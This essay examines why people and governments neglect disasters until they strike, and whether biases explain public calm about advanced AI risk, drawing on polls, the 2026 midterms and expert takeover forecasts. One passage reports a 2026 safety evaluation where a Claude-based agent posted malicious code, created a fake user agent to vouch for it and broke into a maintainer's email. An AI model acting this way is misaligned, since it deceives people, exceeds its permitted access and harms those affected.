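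In France, Morvan and Paty (2023) found in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* that prevention plans reduced the damage disasters did to municipal budgets, but voters did not reward mayors for them. After Germany's 2021 floods, incumbents who promised reconstruction money gained votes, according to *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action* on The Journal of Politics Blog. The Green Party's support rose nationally, then returned to its earlier level within weeks.

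In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short dispute the conclusion that voters don't care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Participants also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

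Before the survey distinguished prevention from relief, 30 per cent of participants brought up prevention themselves when asked for their thoughts on disaster spending, almost as many as brought up relief (33 per cent). This suggests that support for prevention did not come only from the survey's explanation of it. Gilens and colleagues also found that, in real votes, Americans had approved 82 per cent of state referendums on disaster prevention, compared with 75 per cent of similar referendums on all subjects. There were only 11 prevention measures, so two more defeats would have lowered the rate to 64 per cent.

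Both sets of results can be true if voters want prevention but don't notice when they get it. A relief cheque arrives after an event everybody has heard about, whereas a stronger levee gets no news coverage until a flood tests it, and perhaps not even then. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that state legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than about preparedness. A legislator who believes this has little reason to publicise a new levee, so voters don't learn who was responsible for it.

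A disaster elsewhere can give a risk the publicity it lacked. In January 2005 experts called the poor state of the levees in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The next year 64 per cent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control. Support reached 67 per cent in Los Angeles County, even though most of the work would not directly protect it.

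### Before and after Covid

American spending on pandemics has followed a similar course. In November 2005, with a deadly bird flu spreading in Asia, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic, and within eight months Congress had provided $6.1 billion. Routine funding then shrank. Federal grants that help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002, just after the September 11 and anthrax attacks, to $675 million in 2020. Grants for hospitals fell from $515 million in 2004 to $276 million in 2020. The national stockpile handed out about 85 million protective masks during the 2009 flu pandemic, and officials did not replace most of them.

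Congress then provided about $4.6 trillion in response to Covid, almost 7,000 times the 2020 grants to health departments. Most of this supported households and businesses, and no realistic preparation would have made all of it unnecessary. But an extra $10 billion a year for the previous ten years would have paid for itself if it had reduced this spending by a little over 2 per cent. It is uncertain whether it would have done so. The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States as the best-prepared country, but the country's response to Covid was poor.

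Even the worst pandemic in a century did not produce a lasting commitment to preparation. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years, and in 2022 it asked for $88 billion over five years. Congress funded neither plan. Yet in the survey by Gilens and colleagues, even majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government said that the government should have spent more on preparing before Covid. When the researchers repeated part of the survey in 2023, support for spending more on disaster prevention in general had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, about twice as much as support for relief. Most people still put prevention first.

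### Explanations that don't require a bias

Insurance records, election results and budgets can show that people and governments often neglect a risk until a disaster and then act in a burst, but not which psychological mechanism causes this, because a disaster changes many things at once. Someone whose street has just flooded has a vivid memory of it, thinks about floods more often and may have learned that the official map was wrong. Temporal discounting is the hardest mechanism to reconcile with the burst, since a flood this year doesn't bring the next one any closer. It could help explain why people prepare so little the rest of the time, but so could several ordinary incentives.

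Most flood insurance in Gallagher's data cost 30 to 40 per cent more than the damage it was expected to cover. A homeowner who could afford to repair the damage might sensibly refuse to pay that much. People respond to price. EconoFact, which summarises economic research, reports that a recent change in how the programme sets prices increased the number of policies not renewed each year from 31,000 to 84,000. Liao and Mulder (2024) found in *What's at Stake?* that owning only a small share of one's home distorts demand for insurance, presumably because the lender would bear much of the loss.

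Cost is probably only part of the reason people go without flood insurance. *Flood Underinsurance* (2024), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compares insurance with expected flood damage and estimates that 70 per cent of uninsured households would benefit from buying it, even as prices rise. This comes close to showing that people underweight the risk relative to the expected damage. The paper also finds that underinsurance is strongly correlated with people's beliefs about climate risks, so how they judge the danger may be at least part of the cause.

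**Expected government aid.** People may buy less insurance if they expect the government to rescue them. Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, in *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Private Demand for Insurance?*, tested this using differences in aid caused by political influence. A summary of the research, *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Reduce the Demand for Insurance Protection?*, reports that raising the average grant in an area by $1,000 reduced the average person's demand for insurance by up to $6,000. That is a small part of a policy that can cover $250,000 of damage to a house. People did not cancel their policies, and where grants were small they bought more insurance, probably because they saw how little the aid covered. Expected aid therefore seems to affect how much insurance people buy more than whether they buy it.

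**Election cycles.** A president who pays for a levee takes the political damage immediately, while much of the benefit may come under a successor. Relief doesn't have this drawback, and politicians seem to know it. Healy and Malhotra found that a county received about 1.8 per cent more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote it had given the president's party at the previous election. They found no such clear pattern for preparation. Even a politician who cared a great deal about the distant future might choose relief to stay in office.

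**Shared benefits.** A flood barrier protects every house behind it, whoever paid for it. If a dollar spent on the barrier prevents $15 of damage spread evenly over 100 households, each household gains 15 cents, so none of them would pay for it alone. Countries face the same problem with pandemics, because a country that stops an outbreak early protects the whole world but pays the entire cost. This *collective action problem* could lead to neglect even if everybody judged the risk perfectly. The usual solution is to make everyone contribute, through taxes or a treaty.

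### Protecting the ozone layer

Governments acted to protect the ozone layer even though the threat was distant and hard to visualise, which suggests that these qualities are not the main obstacles to preparation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Nobody could see the gases or the damage, and most of the resulting skin cancers would occur decades later. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

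The incentives to agree to the Montreal Protocol were unusually good. America's Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion in benefits, so the country with the most influence over the talks hardly faced a collective action problem. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

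Psychology may have helped too. Skin cancer is familiar and frightening, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica, which newspapers called a hole. This discovery came seven years after the ban on sprays, so it can't explain the ban, but it may have made the treaty easier to agree. One success can't show how much of the credit belongs to the incentives, but it does show that governments can respond to a threat that is invisible, decades away and known mainly from scientific models.

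Preparation for the year 2000 computer fault had the advantage of a fixed deadline, so nobody could put the work off indefinitely. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that they would fail when 99 became 00. A bank that ignored the problem also risked the failure of its own systems. American businesses and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs, according to the Commerce Department. Very little went wrong, even in some countries that had done much less, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or wasted much of the money.

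Advanced AI has no fixed arrival date, and experts disagree about whether a serious but limited accident would give warning before a disaster. The incentives to prepare are also weaker than they were for the ozone layer or the computer fault. An AI company that delays a product to make it safer bears most of the cost, while most of the people it protects are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

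## Surveys of how people rank risks from AI

Weak incentives could explain why people who think advanced AI is dangerous do little about it, but many people may not think it is. Someone who does nothing may believe that such AI will probably never exist, is a long way off, will be harmless, or is dangerous but matters less than other problems.

These views call for different explanations. People who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely may be judging its probability by how hard it is to imagine. Temporal discounting applies only to people who expect the danger but think it is far off. People who expect powerful AI to be harmless may believe that a catastrophe so undeserved could not happen. Those who think it is dangerous but rank it below other risks may seldom think about it. Any of these views could also be a reasonable response to the evidence, so surveys are better at ruling out a bias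 than at showing that one is present.

### Likelihood and severity

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans about 15 global risks. Respondents estimated how likely each risk was within ten years and rated its impact, with 2 meaning moderate. In the results published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, "harmful consequences of AI" had an average likelihood of 45 per cent, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest. Its average impact rating was 2.29, and only failure to address climate change was rated lower (2.25).

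People gave AI an average probability of 45 per cent, so they were hardly dismissing the risk. It ranked last because they gave high probabilities to every risk, including 69 per cent for natural disasters. A low rank is also poor evidence that a danger is remote. For example, the spread of infectious diseases ranked fourth-lowest for likelihood within two years of Covid's appearance.

The descriptions of the risks may have affected the ratings. The four lowest impact scores went to the four vaguest descriptions: the harmful consequences of AI and of synthetic biology, failure to address climate change, and failure of governance. "Extreme weather events" scored 2.73, well above failure to address climate change, which would make such events worse. People would be expected to rate the risks this way if they judged dangers by how easily they could picture them. But a vague description also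 covers mild outcomes, so people could sensibly give it a lower score.

AI still ranked low five years later. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, describe surveys from early 2023 in which 28 per cent of Americans and 20 per cent of British people saw a real risk of AI causing a breakdown of civilisation within fifty years. AI had the lowest figure of any risk on the list, and people were more concerned about war, terrorism, climate change and pandemics.

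People seem much more worried when a survey covers only AI. In another 2023 poll, half of about 1,000 American voters said they were very or extremely concerned that AI might cause human extinction. Even more, 81 per cent, were concerned about AI being used to steal their personal data. Dreksler and colleagues warn that such results may overstate concern, because respondents don't have to compare AI with anything else. They also point out that questions about concern don't separate likelihood from severity. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible may still say they are extremely concerned about it because it would be so terrible.

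Loss of control comes to mind when people think about AI. In a survey that asked almost 15,000 Germans to describe their concerns about AI in their own words, ethical concerns were fairly rare, but the most common one was whether AI can or should be controlled. In a 2023 British survey, people could choose up to three of nine AI risks, and 34 per cent chose humans losing control, behind job losses (45 per cent) and a decline in human creativity and problem-solving (35 per cent).

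Two comparisons suggest that the public worries more about AI than experts do, so the public does not seem to worry too little if expert opinion is the standard. In October 2023, 400 American voters rated every large-scale risk from AI as both more likely and more damaging than 120 AI researchers did. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts, using short scenarios such as AI regarding humans as a threat. The experts generally thought the scenarios more likely but less risky than the public did.

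This doesn't prove that the public exaggerates the risks. The focusing illusion may lead people who build AI to overrate its benefits, and knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on catastrophes. But anyone who argues that bias makes the public worry too little can't use the average AI researcher's level of worry as the standard.

### When people expect advanced AI

The most detailed evidence on when people expect AI to change society comes from Sweden. For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza sent a questionnaire to a random sample of adults between June and October 2024 and received 1,026 replies, a response rate of 25 per cent. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six outcomes and, if they said yes, estimated when.

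| Outcome | Within 10 years | In 11 to 20 years | In more than 20 years | Will not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 21% | 4% | 17% |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 28% | 11% | 2% | 59% |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 28% | 10% | 1% | 61% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20% | 16% | 4% | 60% |
| AI does all types of jobs as well as humans | 13% | 10% | 5% | 72% |
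| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 10% | 14% | 11% | 66% |

Temporal discounting can explain little of this, because two-thirds of respondents said uncontrollable superintelligence would not happen, and people can't discount a loss they don't expect. Only 11 per cent of all respondents expected it to arrive more than twenty years from now, and about half of those who expected it at all thought it would arrive within fifteen years.

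Wishful thinking doesn't fit the pattern well either. People doubted that AI would greatly improve living standards about as often as they doubted that it would cause mass unemployment or damage democracy. Wishful thinkers should have been readier to expect the good outcome. People were confident about medicine, but AI had already had successes there. The pattern looks more like a general reluctance to expect dramatic change, which fits Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion that people imagine futures in which nearly everything stays the same.

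However, the questionnaire probably exaggerates how firmly people reject these outcomes. Respondents could say only that AI will or will not lead to each outcome, and Fors Connolly and colleagues counted "will not" as "never". Someone who saw an alarming 30 per cent chance of uncontrollable superintelligence would presumably have chosen "will not", along with people who considered it impossible.

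Wording also affects answers about human-level AI. More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI to do all types of jobs as well as humans, perhaps because they could think of a few jobs, such as priest or nurse, that they would always want a person to do. Wording affects experts' answers too. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming humans at every *task* by 2047, but a 50 per cent chance of automating every *occupation* only by 2116.

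By contrast, Americans surveyed in 2023 did not seem to think of advanced AI as distant. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI, asked them how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI), human-level AI and superintelligence would be created. The median answers were two years for AGI and five years for each of the other two.

The survey didn't define any of these terms, so someone impressed by ChatGPT might have thought that AGI had almost arrived. Asking *when* something will be created also suggests that it will be. The 2026 survey by Forecasting Research, which asked about a precisely defined set of software tasks, found that the public expected slower progress than experts did. Together, these surveys show that many people have no settled view about when advanced AI will arrive, and that whether it seems near to them depends largely on the question they are asked.

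### People who expect the world to end soon

Growiec and Prettner's model suggests that people who think a catastrophe is close might lose interest in the future instead of trying to protect it. Research led by the psychologist Matthew Billet provides some evidence about whether this happens.

UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that about a third of the 1,409 Americans in the study expected the world to end within their lifetime. Billet and his colleagues measured how soon people expected the end, whether they thought humans or divine forces would cause it, how much influence they felt they had over it, and whether they expected it to be ultimately good or bad. They also asked about economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological threats.

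People who thought that the end of the world was near and that humans were causing it saw these threats as more serious and supported more extreme action against them. Those who thought that divine forces control the end were less likely to support prevention. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, the researchers also surveyed Canadians and found similar beliefs, but did not test whether those beliefs affected how Canadians responded to threats.

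Billet thinks the results challenge the idea that people who expect the world to end simply care less about the future. But the results don't refute Growiec and Prettner, who make an exception for measures that people expect to work. People who blame humans for a danger may well think humans can stop it, so this exception could apply to them.

The study can't show that expecting the world to end makes people want action. Alarm about climate change, for example, might lead someone both to expect the end and to want drastic policies. Still, the study suggests that beliefs about who controls the outcome may matter as much as how distant it seems. Someone who expects the world to end next year and can picture it in detail may still oppose trying to prevent it if she thinks it is in God's hands.

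### Changes in concern since 2024

In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, 64 per cent of American respondents said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The figure was 49 per cent in the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, but the two surveys may differ in wording and method.

Questions that the same pollster has repeated are a better guide to trends. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 people to choose any words that described their feelings about advances in AI. Quinnipiac (2026) asked about job opportunities, and The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports the same poll's question about AI's effect on daily life. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to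 Technology* (2026) gives Gallup's figures on workers.

| Answer | Pollster | Earlier result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June) |
| "Concerned" about advances in AI | YouGov | 49% (March 2024) | 47% (March–April) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March) |
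| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March) |
| Worried that technology could make own job obsolete (workers) | Gallup | 20% (2025) | 27% (September) |

General concern about AI has hardly changed, but expectations of particular harms have risen sharply. The availability heuristic could explain this if people now find it easier to think of someone who lost work to AI. But AI also became much better at paid work during this period, so people had good reason to revise their expectations. None of these questions mentions extinction or loss of control, and the increases may have nothing to do with either.

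### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

The American midterm elections in November 2026, in which AI was a newly prominent issue, tested whether this concern had become a political priority. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres.

Few voters brought up AI unprompted. In July, Pew asked 2,779 registered voters which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about, and let them answer in their own words. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, report that 29 per cent named an economic issue. They list every topic named by at least 4 per cent of voters, and AI isn't among them.

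In a Washington Post poll the same month, voters described the most important factors in their decision. Ipsos' *Americans’ economic frustrations to loom large in 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that 54 per cent mentioned the economy or high prices. The other factors it lists range from immigration (28 per cent) to health care and abortion (15 per cent), and again don't include AI.

Many more people called AI important when pollsters mentioned it. In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults in October, 35 per cent said AI was among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The share who named AI in Pew's survey was at most an eighth of that.

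Much of this difference comes from how the questions were asked. The AP-NORC survey reminded people of AI, which can make an issue seem more important. It also let them choose several issues, so they could include AI without leaving out another. The shares for the economy (85 per cent), the cost of living (84), health care (69), the war with Iran (64) and AI add up to 337 per cent, so the average person considered more than three of these five issues to be among the most important.

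A question that allows only one answer has the opposite fault. If every voter considered AI the second most important issue, nobody would name it. The Pew result therefore shows that AI was rarely people's first concern, but not that they considered it unimportant. It also doesn't support the idea of a finite pool of worry, because people who can name only one issue have to leave out the others, however much they worry about them.

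The order of priorities looked similar on election day. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) describes a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. About four in ten said the economy was the most important issue facing the country and three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for everything else. The news outlet Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

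Some of those local disputes were about data centres, where AI's drawbacks are close and easy to picture. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that in May, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, and 48 per cent were strongly opposed. Gallup found in October that 30 per cent considered data-centre construction extremely important to their vote. A business professor at Quinnipiac told EconoTimes that public acceptance of AI is tested when it acquires a physical location.

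People may object to a new data centre because it could raise their bills next year and they can ask their council to refuse permission, rather than because a building is easier to picture than the dangers of the AI it runs. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 per cent would support a local data centre and 28 per cent would oppose one. Support fell to 23 per cent if it added $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12 per cent if it added $50. Respondents were reacting to the added cost, which they could do without picturing anything.

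Opposition was 28 per cent in the Politico poll and about 70 per cent in the Gallup poll, which is another reason to be cautious about question wording. More than a third of people in the Politico poll took neither side, and many of them might have objected if pressed to choose. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 71 per cent supported government regulation to slow AI development, but 37 per cent said they opposed it when asked about opposition instead. Those figures add up to 108 per cent, which suggests that some people agree with whatever a pollster puts to them.

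### Why a low priority may be reasonable

In September, 91 per cent of people in a Quinnipiac poll considered safeguards on AI important, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Few voters named AI as the issue they most wanted to hear about, but people can have good reasons for wanting safer AI without making it a priority at an election.

One explanation is that voters had little basis for choosing between candidates on AI. Daniller and colleagues found that 51 per cent of Americans agreed with neither party on AI, a much larger share than for any of the other 11 policy areas in the survey. If both candidates have the same policy on AI, or none, a voter who cares a great deal about it still has to choose on other grounds.

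More immediate problems can also be more urgent. In the Washington Post poll, 65 per cent of Americans said groceries were unaffordable. Someone struggling to feed a family can reasonably want to hear about prices first, even if she thinks AI could be a greater danger in the long run.

Politicians may still take a low ranking as a reason to do nothing. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that only 6 per cent of senior congressional staff surveyed in spring 2026 put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters. The staff may have guessed fairly well what would matter at the polls, but their answers would be a poor guide to whether people want AI regulated.

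To show that voters underweight the risk, a survey would have to compare their priorities with their beliefs about the danger. Two people might both rank AI below the cost of living, even though one thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade is 1 in 10,000 and the other thinks it is 1 in 10. The ranking is much easier to defend for the first person than for the second, but a poll that asks only about priorities would record the same answer for both. Dreksler and colleagues found little research on how people weigh AI against other political issues, or on whether their opinions about AI affect what they do. Only 7 per cent of questions in the database of AI surveys they analysed, which ends in 2023, were about behaviour.

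## Does the evidence support applying these biases to advanced AI?

A poll that asks only about priorities can't show that people underweight the risk from AI. Some writers try to fill the gap with psychology. If people reliably feel too little about dangers that are distant or hard to picture, then someone who feels calm about transformative AI shouldn't trust the feeling, and should prepare more than she feels like preparing. In steps, the argument is:

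1. Vividness, delay, attention and just-world belief distort how people judge risks and act on them.
2. Transformative AI has the features that set off these distortions. It is hard to picture and lies in the future, and most people seldom think about it.
3. On balance, the distortions make people less worried about it, not more.
4. The risk is large enough to justify more preparation than people feel inclined to make.
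5. Therefore, people should prepare more for transformative AI than they feel inclined to.

The case for preparing more for advanced AI depends mostly on whether the risk is large. If it is, people should prepare more whether or not they are biased. Otherwise their calm is justified, and the psychology only explains why they feel it. The psychology matters mainly as a reply to people who say that they would feel more alarmed if AI were really dangerous.

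Support is mixed even for the claim that these mechanisms distort judgement. There is good evidence that people underestimate rare events they have never experienced, but poor evidence that just-world belief makes them doubt future disasters. There is hardly any direct evidence that the distortions reduce worry on balance, and several of them can also increase it.

### Accepting an argument without feeling it

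The argument is most convincing when it describes people who accept the case for AI risk but still can't feel the danger. Bengio was one, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is another. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) recalls that he laughed when somebody first mentioned the danger to him in 2013, and asked if it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later found the arguments strong enough to take seriously, but he still struggled to picture the risk. Someone he asked for help imagining AI killing everyone suggested "whirling knives". He could picture nuclear war as flames and charred cities, but for AI he could only come up with "nano-bots", which he wasn't good at imagining.

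At first he thought his lack of fear might mean the arguments were wrong, since a gut feeling can reflect knowledge that people can't put into words. He came to trust his gut less because he kept being surprised by things he had already predicted. For instance, he had expected language models to improve quickly but was still startled when he used the new ones.

He also found a problem in his own estimates. In 2021 he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the chance that anyone would build AI advanced enough to cause one at 65 per cent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe if such AI is built. He was in effect predicting that, once machines were better than humans at science and strategy, he would feel about 92 per cent sure of survival. He realised that he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more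 than doubled his estimate of the risk.

Carlsmith gives an invented example of how such a mistake arises. Suppose that in 2023 someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that GPT-6, then years away, will be frighteningly capable. If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent, and if it isn't, at 10 per cent. Her estimate in 2023 should therefore be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

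But GPT-6 is so far off that she can't tell how alarmed she would be. She guesses 20 per cent instead of 50, which makes her overall estimate 18 per cent.

This is better evidence of underweighting than a low rank in a poll, because it compares a person's estimate with her own later judgement. But the later judgement could be the mistaken one. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once she boards the plane, and she shouldn't raise her estimate in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more than his present one because his future self will have more evidence. That is a good reason if his worry grows because of something he learns, but not if it grows only because the machine is in front of him.

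Growing worry doesn't prove that someone was biased before, either. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a traveller on a river thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. She also thinks that a waterfall there would have a 10 per cent chance of being big enough to kill her, so her risk of dying is 8 per cent. A mile on, she reaches the place where there would be a sign if there were no waterfall. She sees no sign, so her estimate rises to 10 per cent. She could have predicted that she would probably become more worried, and she made no mistake. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe could become slightly more worried in the same way as it approaches, but a jump from 8 to 50 per cent would need another explanation.

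### Why AI risk is easy to dismiss

Some features of AI itself also make its risks easy to dismiss. It has no precedent, most people find it hard to understand, and the idea of machines taking over can sound silly. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) quotes a *Washington Post* article that called the danger of human extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk" from the fringes of tech culture. The article cited critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research.

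Fear of sounding silly isn't one of the four mechanisms. If this fear is the main reason people ignore AI risk, general advice to care about the future will do little good, and support from respected scientists may help more than vivid descriptions of the risk.

Stuart Russell has a thought experiment that makes the public's calm about advanced AI look strange. As TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells it, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, imagines a new kind of nuclear power that is cheap and abundant but has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within 50 years. He thinks most people would hold off on using it, yet they hear similar figures for AI without much reaction. He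 argues that this is because people judge risks largely by the emotions those risks arouse.

Both comparisons leave out doubt. The reader has to accept the danger as a fact, whereas the figures for AI are estimates that many people don't believe. In a fairer version of Russell's story, astronomers would disagree about whether the message was genuine and whether the aliens were hostile. People might still react too weakly, but their reaction would be less puzzling.

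### A disaster without a warning

A household without flood insurance can buy it after the first flood, but the first serious AI failure might leave no chance to take precautions afterwards. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, from an *accumulative* one, in which smaller harms build up until society can no longer cope. Waiting for evidence of harm makes some sense if the danger is accumulative, but very little if it is decisive.

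Critics reply that there would be warnings. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that there are "multiple natural checkpoints" at which researchers could reduce the danger. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* discusses this reply as one of three main arguments that sceptics use in the media.

Some warnings have already come. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports one described by Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. During a safety evaluation in 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on a public software site to complete its task. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

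This looks like one of the critics' checkpoints, since researchers learned something alarming and nobody died. But a checkpoint only helps if people notice the problem and can act on it. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. The history of floods and pandemics also suggests that people may lose interest within a few years of a warning.

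### When the danger is too vivid

Few future disasters have been described in as much detail as AI catastrophe, though the argument assumes it is hard to picture. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), a sceptic, opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the blogger Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In that ending, an AI covers the prairies with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, then sends drones after survivors in bunkers and submarines.

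Each detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. A story that depends on five steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, has about a 17 per cent chance of coming true. Readers may still find it more believable than a bare statement that AI could kill everyone. The philosopher David Thorstad told the podcaster Jacob Haimes that *AI 2027* presented research as a story, and that much of the research was weak or had never been done.

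However, a disaster can happen in many ways, so one story can be very unlikely without the overall risk being small. Karmarkar and Kupor found that giving the probability of each path lowers people's estimates, so detail can raise or lower those estimates.

By late 2026, the news could make the danger vivid without the help of fiction. In September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. A screenshot in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) shows that Hubinger's post had 37 million views. Franzen (2026) wrote in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that anyone reading the headlines could be forgiven for thinking AI was about to wipe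 out humanity.

Roy-Stang and Davies describe the *illusory truth effect*, the tendency to believe a statement after hearing it many times, even if it contradicts what one already knows. This effect may lead people to believe repeated headlines about extinction, or repeated advertisements that call AI products safe and thoroughly tested, whether or not the claims are true.

A vivid image doesn't always frighten people. The film that came to Carlsmith's mind in 2013 made him laugh. Few voters based their choice on AI in November 2026, despite all the publicity that September. They had other things to consider, but this is some evidence that a lack of vivid warnings was not the main obstacle.

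### Biases among people who worry

People who work on AI risk think about it all day, so the focusing illusion may lead them to exaggerate it. They may also have financial motives. Thorstad told Haimes that philanthropists have moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, from causes such as global health towards AI safety. Much of this money pays for salaries, and he acknowledged taking some himself. Carlsmith suspects that if the danger turns out to be a fantasy, it will be one connected with the worriers' own flaws.

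There is also a selection effect. People who find the arguments convincing are more likely to go into the field, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of randomly chosen experts.

But it is just as easy to find reasons why other people might be biased. Employees of AI companies earn more if the technology succeeds, and a professor who has mocked the danger for years would be embarrassed to change his mind. Since almost everyone has a motive of this kind, pointing out motives doesn't settle who is right. People who speak against their own interests, as Coxon did by giving up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world, deserve a little more attention. Resigning shows that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong.

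Another criticism is that people who warn about AI do harm even if they are sincere. Marcus argues that warnings of extinction have made AI companies richer, because investors take them as evidence of how powerful the technology is. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, argues that too much attention to superintelligence undermines effective regulation. These are reasons to word warnings carefully, but they are not evidence about the size of the risk.

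### How near advanced AI now is

The argument also assumes that transformative AI is distant, and some experts no longer think so. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would be in charge on Earth as humans are now, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the American military. He thinks the risk over three years is "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can.

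A week later he told Patel that the risk of AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and that on the current path there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he was speaking as a private citizen. He had changed his mind partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

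The one-year and three-year figures are compatible. A steady risk of 10 per cent a year would add up to only 27 per cent over three years, but Christiano expects much of the risk to come after the first year, and the coin flip assumes that companies move at full speed.

Other experts disagree about the date. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that monumental changes may come within months rather than years. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord says that transformative AI is probably a decade away. Ord was speaking before the autumn's mathematical results, but even a decade is much sooner than the "decades to centuries" Bengio once expected.

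If the danger is this close, temporal discounting can't explain much of people's neglect of it. The table applies three of the discount rates from earlier experiments to a loss at different points in the future.

| Discount rate taken from | Weight left after 3 years | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices about parking fines | 85% | 63% | 40% |
| Choices about saving lives | about 60% | 33% | 17% |
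| The average experiment on money | 43% | 6% | 0.1% |

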